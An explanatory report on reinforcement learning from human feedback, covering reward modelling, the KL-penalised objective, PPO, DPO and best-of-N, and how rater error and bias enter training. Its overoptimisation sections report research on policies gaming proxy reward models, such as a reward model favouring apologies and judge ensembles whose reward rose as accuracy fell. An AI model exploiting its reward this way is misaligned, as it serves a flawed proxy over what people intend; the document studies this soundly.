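# Human feedback in AI alignment: how RLHF works, where human raters fail, and how the feedback process can be redesigned

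## What training on human feedback is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare outputs and choose the ones they prefer, a second model learns to predict those choices, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Researchers developed the method on video games and simulated robots, applied it to language models around 2019, and used it to build the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022. Today RLHF is one part of post-training, the training that follows a language model's initial training on text prediction.

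The people who make these comparisons, called raters, may be paid annotators, specialists or ordinary users. The model can learn from them only what they can perceive, judge and express in the rating format. Researchers who work on human-centred feedback therefore design the rating process around people's abilities instead of treating people as a fixed source of labels.

### Why predicting text is not enough

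During pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Being good at this does not make it answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and the calendar of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead treats the text as a question. It names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

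*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) calls the prediction objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) adds that the objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym, and that it trains the model to imitate bad human writing along with good.

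Nobody has a formula for a good answer that a model could be trained on. For summaries, researchers long relied on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote, but it matches human judgement poorly. The same problem arises outside language. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often produce behaviour that scores well but doesn't satisfy the designer. A person can still tell whether the egg came out right. RLHF relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good result even when they can neither specify nor demonstrate it. It is less likely to work where good results are also hard to recognise.

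### One prompt through the three stages

Stiennon and colleagues give a short example in which a model must summarise a Reddit post in fewer than 48 tokens. In the post, a 20-year-old man says he has his first ever date the next day. He had a girlfriend for three years, but they never really dated. He met the new girl at a festival, and they are going to cycle half an hour to the beach. He is nervous and wants tips.

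Some preparation comes first. Developers fine-tune the pretrained model on examples that people wrote, so that it produces summaries at all. (Ouyang and colleagues count this as step one and fold the collecting of judgements into step two, so "the three steps of RLHF" can mean slightly different things in different papers.)

The next step is to collect judgements. A rater sees the post and two candidate summaries. One, by the poster, mentions the three-year relationship and the terror. The other, by the fine-tuned model, mentions a girl he met a few days ago but leaves out that this is his first date. The rater should choose the summary that more faithfully conveys the post to somebody who cannot read it. If the rater picks the poster's version, a preference pair is added to the dataset. It contains the post, the two summaries and the choice, but not the rater's reasons.

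Next, developers fit the reward model. They take a copy of the language model, alter its last layer so that it outputs a single number, and train it on tens of thousands of pairs until the summaries that raters chose tend to get the higher number. The reward model can then score summaries that no person has seen. This makes the method affordable, because reinforcement learning, which improves a system by trial and reward, may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues considered it prohibitively expensive to have a person supply the reward throughout. Raters can't score the responses in advance either, because the model's responses keep changing as it learns, as Sharon Zhou explains in a series on post-training for O'Reilly.

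In the last stage, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a new summary of the beach post. The reward model gives it a score, say 1.3 on a scale where the human-written summaries average zero, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make such a summary more likely. This repeats across many posts without a human rater. Training also penalizes the policy for moving far from the reference model, the model as it was before this stage, because the reward model's scores are least reliable on text unlike anything the raters compared. Developers can then send new summaries to raters and repeat the whole process.

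The trained model's published summary of the post mentions the first date, the bicycle ride, the request for tips and the nervousness. It leaves out the festival and the former girlfriend, and uses part of its 48 tokens for a closing "Thanks!"

### From live trainers to hired labellers

In TAMER, an early system that Knox and Stone presented in 2009, a human trainer watched an agent act and scored its actions, and the system learned a reward model from the scores. COACH, a somewhat later method, used a trainer's praise and criticism to adjust the policy more directly. Some methods of this period learned only while the trainer was giving feedback, so they could not be used for tasks like Atari games that take thousands of hours of play to learn.

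Christiano and colleagues needed so little human feedback that their method could scale. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. The agent received feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. The team used about an hour of these comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which nobody had an obvious formula. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) reports, however, that the results with real people were mixed, that the method did not always perform as well as the alternatives, and that Atari games still took around 5,500 comparisons.

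When OpenAI researchers tried human feedback on summarisation in 2019, the weak point was the raters' task. Labellers liked summaries that copied passages from the source, so the model learned to copy, and the researchers thought the results were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues later changed how they worked with labellers as well as the technical method. They wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback on their work, until labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. They used 64,832 comparisons to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the preference was due to length, because the models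 trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries. With length held constant, preference for these models fell by about five percentage points, but people still chose the summaries of a larger version, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time.

InstructGPT, described in a paper by Ouyang and colleagues, extended the method from summaries to nearly anything a customer might type. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen partly for how well they spotted potentially harmful outputs. They wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked four to nine outputs per prompt for 33,000 prompts. Ranking four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels.

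Labellers then preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model of the same design and more than a hundred times the size. When the two models were the same size, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default on its API in January 2022. When it announced ChatGPT that autumn, it described the training as the same method with slight differences in data collection.

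Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge limits to the comparison. Part of the gain came from simply imitating the contractors' answers. The labellers had not written most of the prompts, so they were guessing what a stranger wanted. A separate group of labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which is evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people, but both groups came from the same vendors. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the input, the rate of invented material fell from 41% to 21%, while two standard tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. Ouyang and colleagues describe the result as alignment to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and themselves, and make no claim about human values in general.

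### What "human in the loop" can mean

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced these models, described them as "trained with humans in the loop". The phrase has several meanings, and confusing them makes RLHF sound like closer supervision than it is.

OpenAI meant that people in the loop label data, and the policy trains on the results later, without them. A person can also act as a teacher, as in TAMER, watching the model learn and adapting each piece of feedback to what it has just done. The 2017 experiments fell between the two. Contractors compared clips while the agent was still training, and Christiano and colleagues found that this improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. As models grew, people moved further from the training process. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, sent their labellers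 large batches and retrained between batches.

In discussions of deployed systems, the phrase usually means a person who approves or blocks a decision, such as a doctor who signs off on a machine's diagnosis. That person may have no influence on training, and even a model trained extensively with RLHF can act without anyone's approval.

RLHF already has a human in the loop as a labeller. Most proposals for redesigning feedback change what the labeller sees and which question the labeller answers, or bring back some of the interactive teaching that the field gave up in order to scale. Human approval while the model is in use is a separate safeguard that better ratings do not provide.

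### Alignment in two directions

The account so far treats people as fixed and the model as the only thing that changes. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) disputes this, drawing on a review of more than 400 papers from machine learning, natural language processing and human-computer interaction. Its framework has one half called aligning AI to humans, which covers building human specifications into training, steering and customisation. The other half, aligning humans to AI, covers how people come to understand AI systems, criticise them, work with them and adapt to them. The framework also aims for people to be able to identify and stop risky behaviour in systems already in use, so the second name is unfortunate, since it can sound like a demand that people conform.

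In RLHF, a preference pair records what a rater preferred at the time, given what they then understood about what the model can do and how it fails. If using assistants changes what people want from them, a reward model trained on last year's labels will predict outdated preferences. A rater who has learned where a model tends to go wrong will probably also label the same pair differently, so teaching raters is a way to change the model.

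Following earlier philosophical work, Shen and colleagues also distinguish several things a model could be aligned to: instructions, intentions, the preferences that behaviour reveals, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, interests, and values. They choose values as the target. Standard RLHF works with expressed choices, which are closest to revealed preferences, so the objections they list to revealed preferences apply directly to it: people prefer some things that harm them, and they adapt their preferences to their circumstances. The framework organises research but does not test whether two-way feedback methods produce better models.

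### Human ratings in 2026

Human raters no longer supply most of the training signal by volume. In the November 2026 version of the book, Lambert divides post-training into instruction tuning on example answers, preference tuning (which includes RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last, a program checks the output, for instance by running code or comparing a math answer with the known one. Such checks cost little and scale well, but Zhou notes that they work only where somebody can define "correct" for a machine, which excludes helpfulness and tone.

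Preference tuning is now one part of a long process, and published recipes combine it with other sources of training signal. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million instruction examples, mostly machine-written, then about a million preference pairs, then some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, relied mainly on large-scale training on checkable problems and finished with a round that combined checkable rewards with preference-based reward models. For several recent models, developers trained separate expert versions and then merged their skills into one model. Kimi K3, for example, used nine such specialists.

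AI models can also judge responses in place of people. By Lambert's figures, one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. AI models have largely replaced people for writing example answers. Academic studies find that AI preference labels work about as well as human ones, but the leading laboratories still buy human labels and regard them as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI data is consistent but has more systematic bias. That would explain why laboratories still buy human labels, but nobody has published a study of the balance between human and AI data across a broad range of tasks, and some of the demand may come from habit or caution.

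The laboratories have not disclosed how much of the preference data for their newest models comes from humans and how much from AI. In explaining how it develops models such as GPT-4, OpenAI describes post-training as the step that incorporates human choice, but it gives no proportions. NVIDIA has been more open than most. Its Nemotron models use both human preferences collected through Scale AI and feedback from language models, and it has released large sets of the human data. Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

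## How comparisons become a trained model

The reward model has to output a number, but each preference pair it trains on records only a choice. To get numbers from choices, developers have to make an assumption about how people choose, and most RLHF systems use the same one.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, gives every response a score r. The chance that a rater prefers one response to another then depends only on the difference between their scores:

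P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Conversely, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so if 73 raters in 100 choose A, the gap is log(73/27), or about 1.

As Lambert points out, adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any predicted choice, so comparisons determine only the differences between scores, not their absolute level. The beach summary's score of 1.3 was meaningful only because the developers had set the average score of human-written summaries to zero. Two terrible answers can differ by the same amount as two excellent ones, and comparing them doesn't show that both are terrible.

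The gap also reflects how consistently raters choose, not how much the choice matters. It is large if nearly everyone prefers the tidier of two correct answers, but may be close to zero if one answer contains a dangerous mistake that half the raters miss. Because the model uses a single scale, it represents a 73–27 split between people with firmly opposed tastes as one mild shared preference, a problem covered in its own section below.

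To fit the scores, developers adjust the reward model until the choices that raters made become as probable as possible. For each preference pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1, and 1.31 when it trails by 1. Wrongly ranked pairs also produce larger corrections. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 2 points produces about a seventh of the correction of a pair that it ranks wrongly by 2.

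A reward model that gives both responses in every comparison even odds has a loss of 0.69, and training on a small dataset barely improves on that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, report a loss of 0.686 after 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 after 8,000. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, so repetition is a poor substitute for new comparisons. Most developers make a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

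### The training objective and its solution

In the last stage, training rewards the policy for high scores and penalises it for moving away from the reference model. Written as a formula, the objective is:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the policy, E[r(y)] is the average reward of the responses y that it writes, and β is the price of moving. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have shifted:

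KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and large when the policy often writes things that the reference model would almost never write. Its unit, when the logarithm is natural, is the nat. (Some papers use β for the reciprocal, so that a larger β there means stronger optimisation.)

This objective has an exact solution, and the derivation is short. For one prompt, the quantity to maximise is Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]. Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, Σ π(y) · [log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β]. Now define a new distribution,

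π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting it in, the bracket becomes log(π(y)/π_opt(y)) − log Z, and the whole sum becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. The policy has no influence on Z. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions coincide, so the best possible policy is π_opt itself.

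In other words, take the reference model's probability for each response, multiply it by exp(r/β), and rescale. Suppose a prompt has just three possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

The average reward rises from 0.7 under the reference model to 1.35 at β = 1 and 1.76 at β = 0.5, while the divergence rises from 0 to 0.32 and then 0.92 nats. Halving β from 1 to 0.5 therefore adds more divergence and gains less reward than moving from the reference model to β = 1. Adding a constant to all three rewards would not change the resulting policy, because the constant cancels in Z, so it doesn't matter that comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward.

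The same arithmetic can promote a bad answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a case with two ordinary answers, each of which the starting model gives 49% of the time, and a third that it gives 2% of the time. The third is the least acceptable, but it gets the highest score because it contains a feature that the reward model wrongly favours. The reward model looks sound on typical output because it ranks the two common answers correctly. The odds of the third answer against either of the others start at 2 to 49, and optimisation multiplies them by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. The third answer becomes as likely as the other when the gap reaches about 3.2β. Rarity under the starting model is therefore weak protection, because an answer a thousand times rarer than another needs only about 7β more reward to become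 equally likely.

### PPO, DPO and best-of-N

For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute, so practical methods have to approach the solution some other way.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, works by trial and reward, as in the beach example. Once the reward model has scored a batch of responses, the training program deducts the KL penalty token by token. A separate network, usually another copy of the language model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The advantage is the actual reward minus the predicted reward. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

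Developers usually take between one and four update steps on each batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. PPO therefore tracks the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the response was written. Once that ratio has moved far enough in the desired direction, the token stops contributing to the update. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing above 0.12 if its advantage is positive, or below 0.08 if its advantage is negative. This limit is measured from the policy that wrote the batch, while the KL penalty is measured from a reference model that normally stays fixed for the whole run.

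Many newer systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced. GRPO removes the predicting network. Instead, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward relative to the group average. Lambert notes that many developers who train on checkable problems have switched off the KL penalty. This is easier to justify when a program verifies the answer than when a reward model estimates how raters would judge it.

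Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which appeared in May 2023, removes the separate reward model. It begins from the solution above and rearranges it to give the reward:

r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z

Z is as impossible to compute as before, but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, and in that gap the β · log Z terms cancel. What remains is a loss made up entirely of probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the two responses in the pair:

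loss = −log σ( β · log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

In the worked example with β = 1, the logarithms of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97 for the three answers. These equal the rewards 0, 1 and 2 minus a constant, 1.03, as the algebra requires. A developer can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, without reinforcement learning or generating new responses during training.

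This makes DPO easy to run with relatively little compute, and the developers of Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, among others, have used it. A known weakness is that the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can lower the probability of both as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to text that nobody compared. The pairs also tend to come from other models or an earlier version of the policy. According to Lambert, several careful comparisons found that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but the starting model and the data matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

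In best-of-N selection, the model writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The model's parameters don't change. The distribution of selected responses diverges from the reference model by log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 nats for N = 10 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The method uses extra compute every time the model is used, instead of during training. To avoid this, developers can fine-tune the model on the selected responses, which is called rejection sampling.

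### Overoptimisation

All of these methods search for responses that raters are predicted to like, and a hard enough search will find responses for which the prediction is wrong. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Such overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy still earns high reward on new prompts, but the reward no longer tracks what people want.

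Measuring this with people would take a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang's team had built. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking whichever response the gold model scored higher as preferred. They held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

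The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and the initial policy, the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

R is the improvement in gold score over the starting policy. The fitted coefficients a and b differ between the methods and between reward models. (The paper calls them α and β, but that β is unrelated to the KL penalty.) Roughly, a sets the early gain and b sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the corresponding factor is about seven.

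Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it in a new experiment up to N = 60,000, and it held. That is better evidence than a close fit to the data used to choose the formula. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Ranked by a small proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's, which shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

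The gold score can fall only if the proxy gets worse as the policy changes. Random error alone would not make it fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, and both followed bell curves, selecting for a higher proxy score would always raise the gold score too, though by less (half as much, if the noise varies as much as the gold score). Gao and colleagues suggest how the proxy could get worse with length. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the reward model would keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another case, in which a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies.

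Larger proxies did better, mainly because b shrank as they grew. Larger policies started out better and so gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence as those of smaller policies. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same reward, which makes KL a poor measure for comparing methods.

DPO is also prone to overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that, like DPO, have no separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the decline can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

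### When the KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is meant to prevent overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues set it to zero in most of their runs. When they switched it on, it acted like early stopping, because the policy converged sooner but its gold score at any given divergence was no better. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Lambert, by contrast, writes that a stronger penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given divergence.

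In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove when the penalty can and can't protect the policy. They treat the reward as true quality plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. In a light-tailed distribution such as the bell curve, the chance of an error larger than t shrinks at least exponentially as t grows, while in a heavy-tailed distribution it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

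A hypothetical example shows why this matters. Suppose that under the reference model, the chance that a response earns a reward above t is 1/t², which is a heavy tail. One response in a million then earns more than 1,000, and these responses earn 2,000 on average. A policy that writes them 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves like the reference model, raises its average reward by about 20 with a KL divergence from the reference model of only 0.08 nats. Responses that earn more than a million occur once in a trillion, and writing them once in 100,000 times gives the same gain with a divergence of less than 0.0002 nats. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of exp(−t), even the first policy would have a divergence of nearly 10 nats.

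So with heavy-tailed error, some policies have arbitrarily high reward and arbitrarily low divergence but no more true quality than the reference model. These policies score arbitrarily well on the penalised objective for any value of β. Training may not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would grow together. They also prove that loosening the penalty raises true quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself has no upper limit.

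To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked roughly bell-shaped on most of the text they tried, and a deliberate search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting. A policy that used the best of these sequences 1% of the time would have gained only 0.03 in reward for 13 nats of KL divergence from the reference model. This is encouraging, but it covers only two models, both from 2023, and a light-tailed total score is only indirect evidence about the error. The independence assumption is weaker still, because they say that real reward models seem to violate it. The penalty also does little about errors that the reference model already makes often, such as agreeing with the user. The section on sycophancy gives the exact condition for this.

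### What more labels, more reward models and fresh labels achieve

If the trouble is that the proxy mispredicts the gold score, the obvious remedy is a better proxy. Gao and colleagues found that more data helped but could not reduce the effect to a clean rule. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

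√min(log M, K)

The reasoning comes from a simple selection problem. The largest of many numbers drawn from a bell curve increases slowly with the number of draws. The best of 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Labels let the policy choose among more candidates, while the KL budget limits how selective it can be, and the tighter of these two limits determines how much the policy can improve. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of labels, since a larger one risks overoptimisation.

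Aouad and colleagues repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted the results well, and much better than straight-line or square-root growth, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well. By the formula alone, a 500-fold increase in comparisons would raise the gain by only about 40%. The pattern also held when noise made a third of the labels contradict the gold model's ranking. That noise was random and centred on the truth, however, unlike the errors of raters who share a misconception.

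Another approach is to train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores by averaging them, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty where they disagree. If the models make different errors, a response that one scores too highly will usually get lower scores from the rest. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best attainable reward at a rate of 1/√n for n reward models, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many models. If the models share a flaw, they all push the policy towards it, and adding more of them doesn't help.

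Reward models trained on the same labels from the same pretrained model have much in common. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews evidence that ensembles are more robust when their members come from separate pretraining runs than when they differ only in fine-tuning, and that even then all members share some failures. It also cites a 2022 result by Gleave and Irving, who used disagreement within an ensemble to choose which pairs to label next and did no better than choosing at random.

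Mixing models from different developers is not enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learning to solve grade-school math problems was rewarded according to how confidently four language models, including itself, judged its solutions to be correct. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The judges had not been trained on human labels, so the experiment is evidence about ensembles in general more than about RLHF reward models.

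As the policy moves away from the text that raters compared, developers can address the cause more directly by collecting comparisons of its current output and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted from their fitted curve that dividing the same total distance into k rounds would raise the final gold score by b · d · log k, so going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two. The extra rounds would not reduce the part of the shortfall that comes from random noise.

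In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran the experiment with small open models, using a gold model in place of raters and four rounds of 1,000 prompts each. Overoptimisation declined from round to round, though for most variants the gains shrank after the third. Training each new reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. It was safer to restart the policy from its original fine-tuned version each round, because policies carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. A small amount of overoptimisation remained in every variant after four rounds.

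### Reward-model error and rater error

In all of these gold-model experiments, the labels came from a model whose scores were correct by definition, so the labels could not be wrong, though a proxy could mispredict them. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They write that overoptimisation also comes from a mismatch between the labels and what people intend, for instance when labellers choose a response that only appears to do what they wanted.

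Suppose a question has a correct answer and a wrong answer that sounds more confident. Out of 100 raters, 90 would choose the correct one, but the reward model scores the wrong one higher because raters had often preferred confident answers in its training pairs. Retraining the model on new comparisons of similar answers will correct this reward-model error, because most raters will choose the correct answers.

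Suppose that 70 raters in 100 choose the wrong answer because they cannot see the mistake. The Bradley-Terry model then scores the wrong answer higher by log(70/30), or 0.85, which accurately reflects the raters' choices. Collecting 10,000 labels instead of 100 makes the estimate ten times as precise but does not correct the error. Nor does training an ensemble or collecting fresh labels reveal it, since both reproduce the same preference. Optimising with a smaller β magnifies the error. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, a policy trained at β = 1 gives the wrong one 70% of the time, the same share as the raters chose, and a policy trained at β = 0.25 gives it 97% of the time.

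Developers usually check a reward model by testing how well it predicts labels they held back from training. This exposes only errors in the reward model, so the reward model in the second case would pass. Finding the mistake requires information that the raters did not have, and preventing it means changing what they can see, what they know or what the developers ask them.

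## Random error and systematic bias in ratings

Random errors in ratings cancel out when developers collect enough labels, but systematic biases do not. A random error is unrelated to the content of the responses and to other raters' mistakes, as when someone clicks the wrong button. A systematic bias pushes many raters' choices in the same direction, as when people trust whichever answer sounds more confident.

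Suppose that a share p of raters prefer answer A, and that each rater records the wrong choice with probability e. The share of labels that favour A is then

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

If 80% of raters prefer A and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, A receives 68% of the labels. A keeps a smaller lead, as it would at any error rate below 50%, but developers need nearly four times as many labels to be equally sure that A leads. The gap between the two Bradley-Terry scores also falls from 1.39 to 0.75, though developers can largely offset this by lowering the KL penalty coefficient β.

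A bias that raters share can change which answer wins. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives the share of labels favoring answer A as p + fδ, where p is the share without the bias, f is the fraction of labels from biased raters, and δ is the shift in those raters' preference for A. Say that 55% of careful raters prefer A, the correct answer. If 40% of the labels come from hurried raters, who are 20 percentage points less likely to choose A, its share drops to 47%. More labels make this worse. A still wins a majority about one time in four with 100 labels, but practically never with 10,000.

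Even small rater biases matter because training can magnify them. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a shift in raters' preference for one answer over another from 50% to 53% multiplies the model's odds of giving the favoured answer by 3.3.

### What majority voting can fix

Developers can ask several raters about each item and take the majority's answer. If five raters judge independently and each is right 75.1% of the time, at least three of them will be right with probability

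p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)² ≈ 0.90

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a much smaller gain. They recruited 475 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to judge whether 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. The reference answer for each sentence was the majority verdict of three raters specially trained in fact-checking. Individual participants were right 75.1% of the time. With an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time.

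The calculation assumes that all items are equally difficult and that raters' errors are unrelated. Suppose instead that 75% of the sentences are easy and 25% are misleading, and that each rater is right 90% of the time on the easy ones but only 30% of the time on the misleading ones. Individual accuracy is still 75%, but a vote of five reaches only 78%. Voting corrects most errors on the easy sentences, but it lowers accuracy on the misleading ones from 30% to 16%. With a thousand raters per sentence, the vote would be right about every easy sentence and wrong about every misleading one, so accuracy would be back at 75%.

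Voting works on sentences that are difficult but not misleading, though it can take many raters. If each rater is right 55% of the time, a majority vote of five is right 59% of the time and a vote of 101 about 84%. The averages from the DeepMind study do not show how many of its sentences were difficult and how many were misleading. The scoring may also have lowered the result a little. Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate", and any mistakes in the reference answers would have counted against raters who were right.

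In a later round, raters saw search results and quotations alongside each sentence. On 280 sentences that an AI fact-checker had been unsure about, individuals were again right 75.1% of the time, but this time voting raised accuracy to 84.5%. Average individual accuracy is therefore a poor predictor of how much voting will help.

Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, who had by then gained experience. Individual raters working without assistance were now right 82.7% of the time, more often than the earlier majority vote on the original sentences. Some of the improvement may come from which raters chose to return rather than from practice.

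Shared errors also make a large dataset less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200, where raters in the same group work under the same conditions. If the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among RLHF raters, so the real loss could be much smaller or larger.

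### Time, pay and instructions

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that raters can give bad ratings when they lose interest, their attention fades or they run short of time. Employers also often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners.

Raters can have very little time for each task. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, paid raters £0.60 to check a pair of chatbot responses for seven kinds of error, and told them to verify facts with Wikipedia or Google. Median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies a typical rater spent less than three minutes on each pair.

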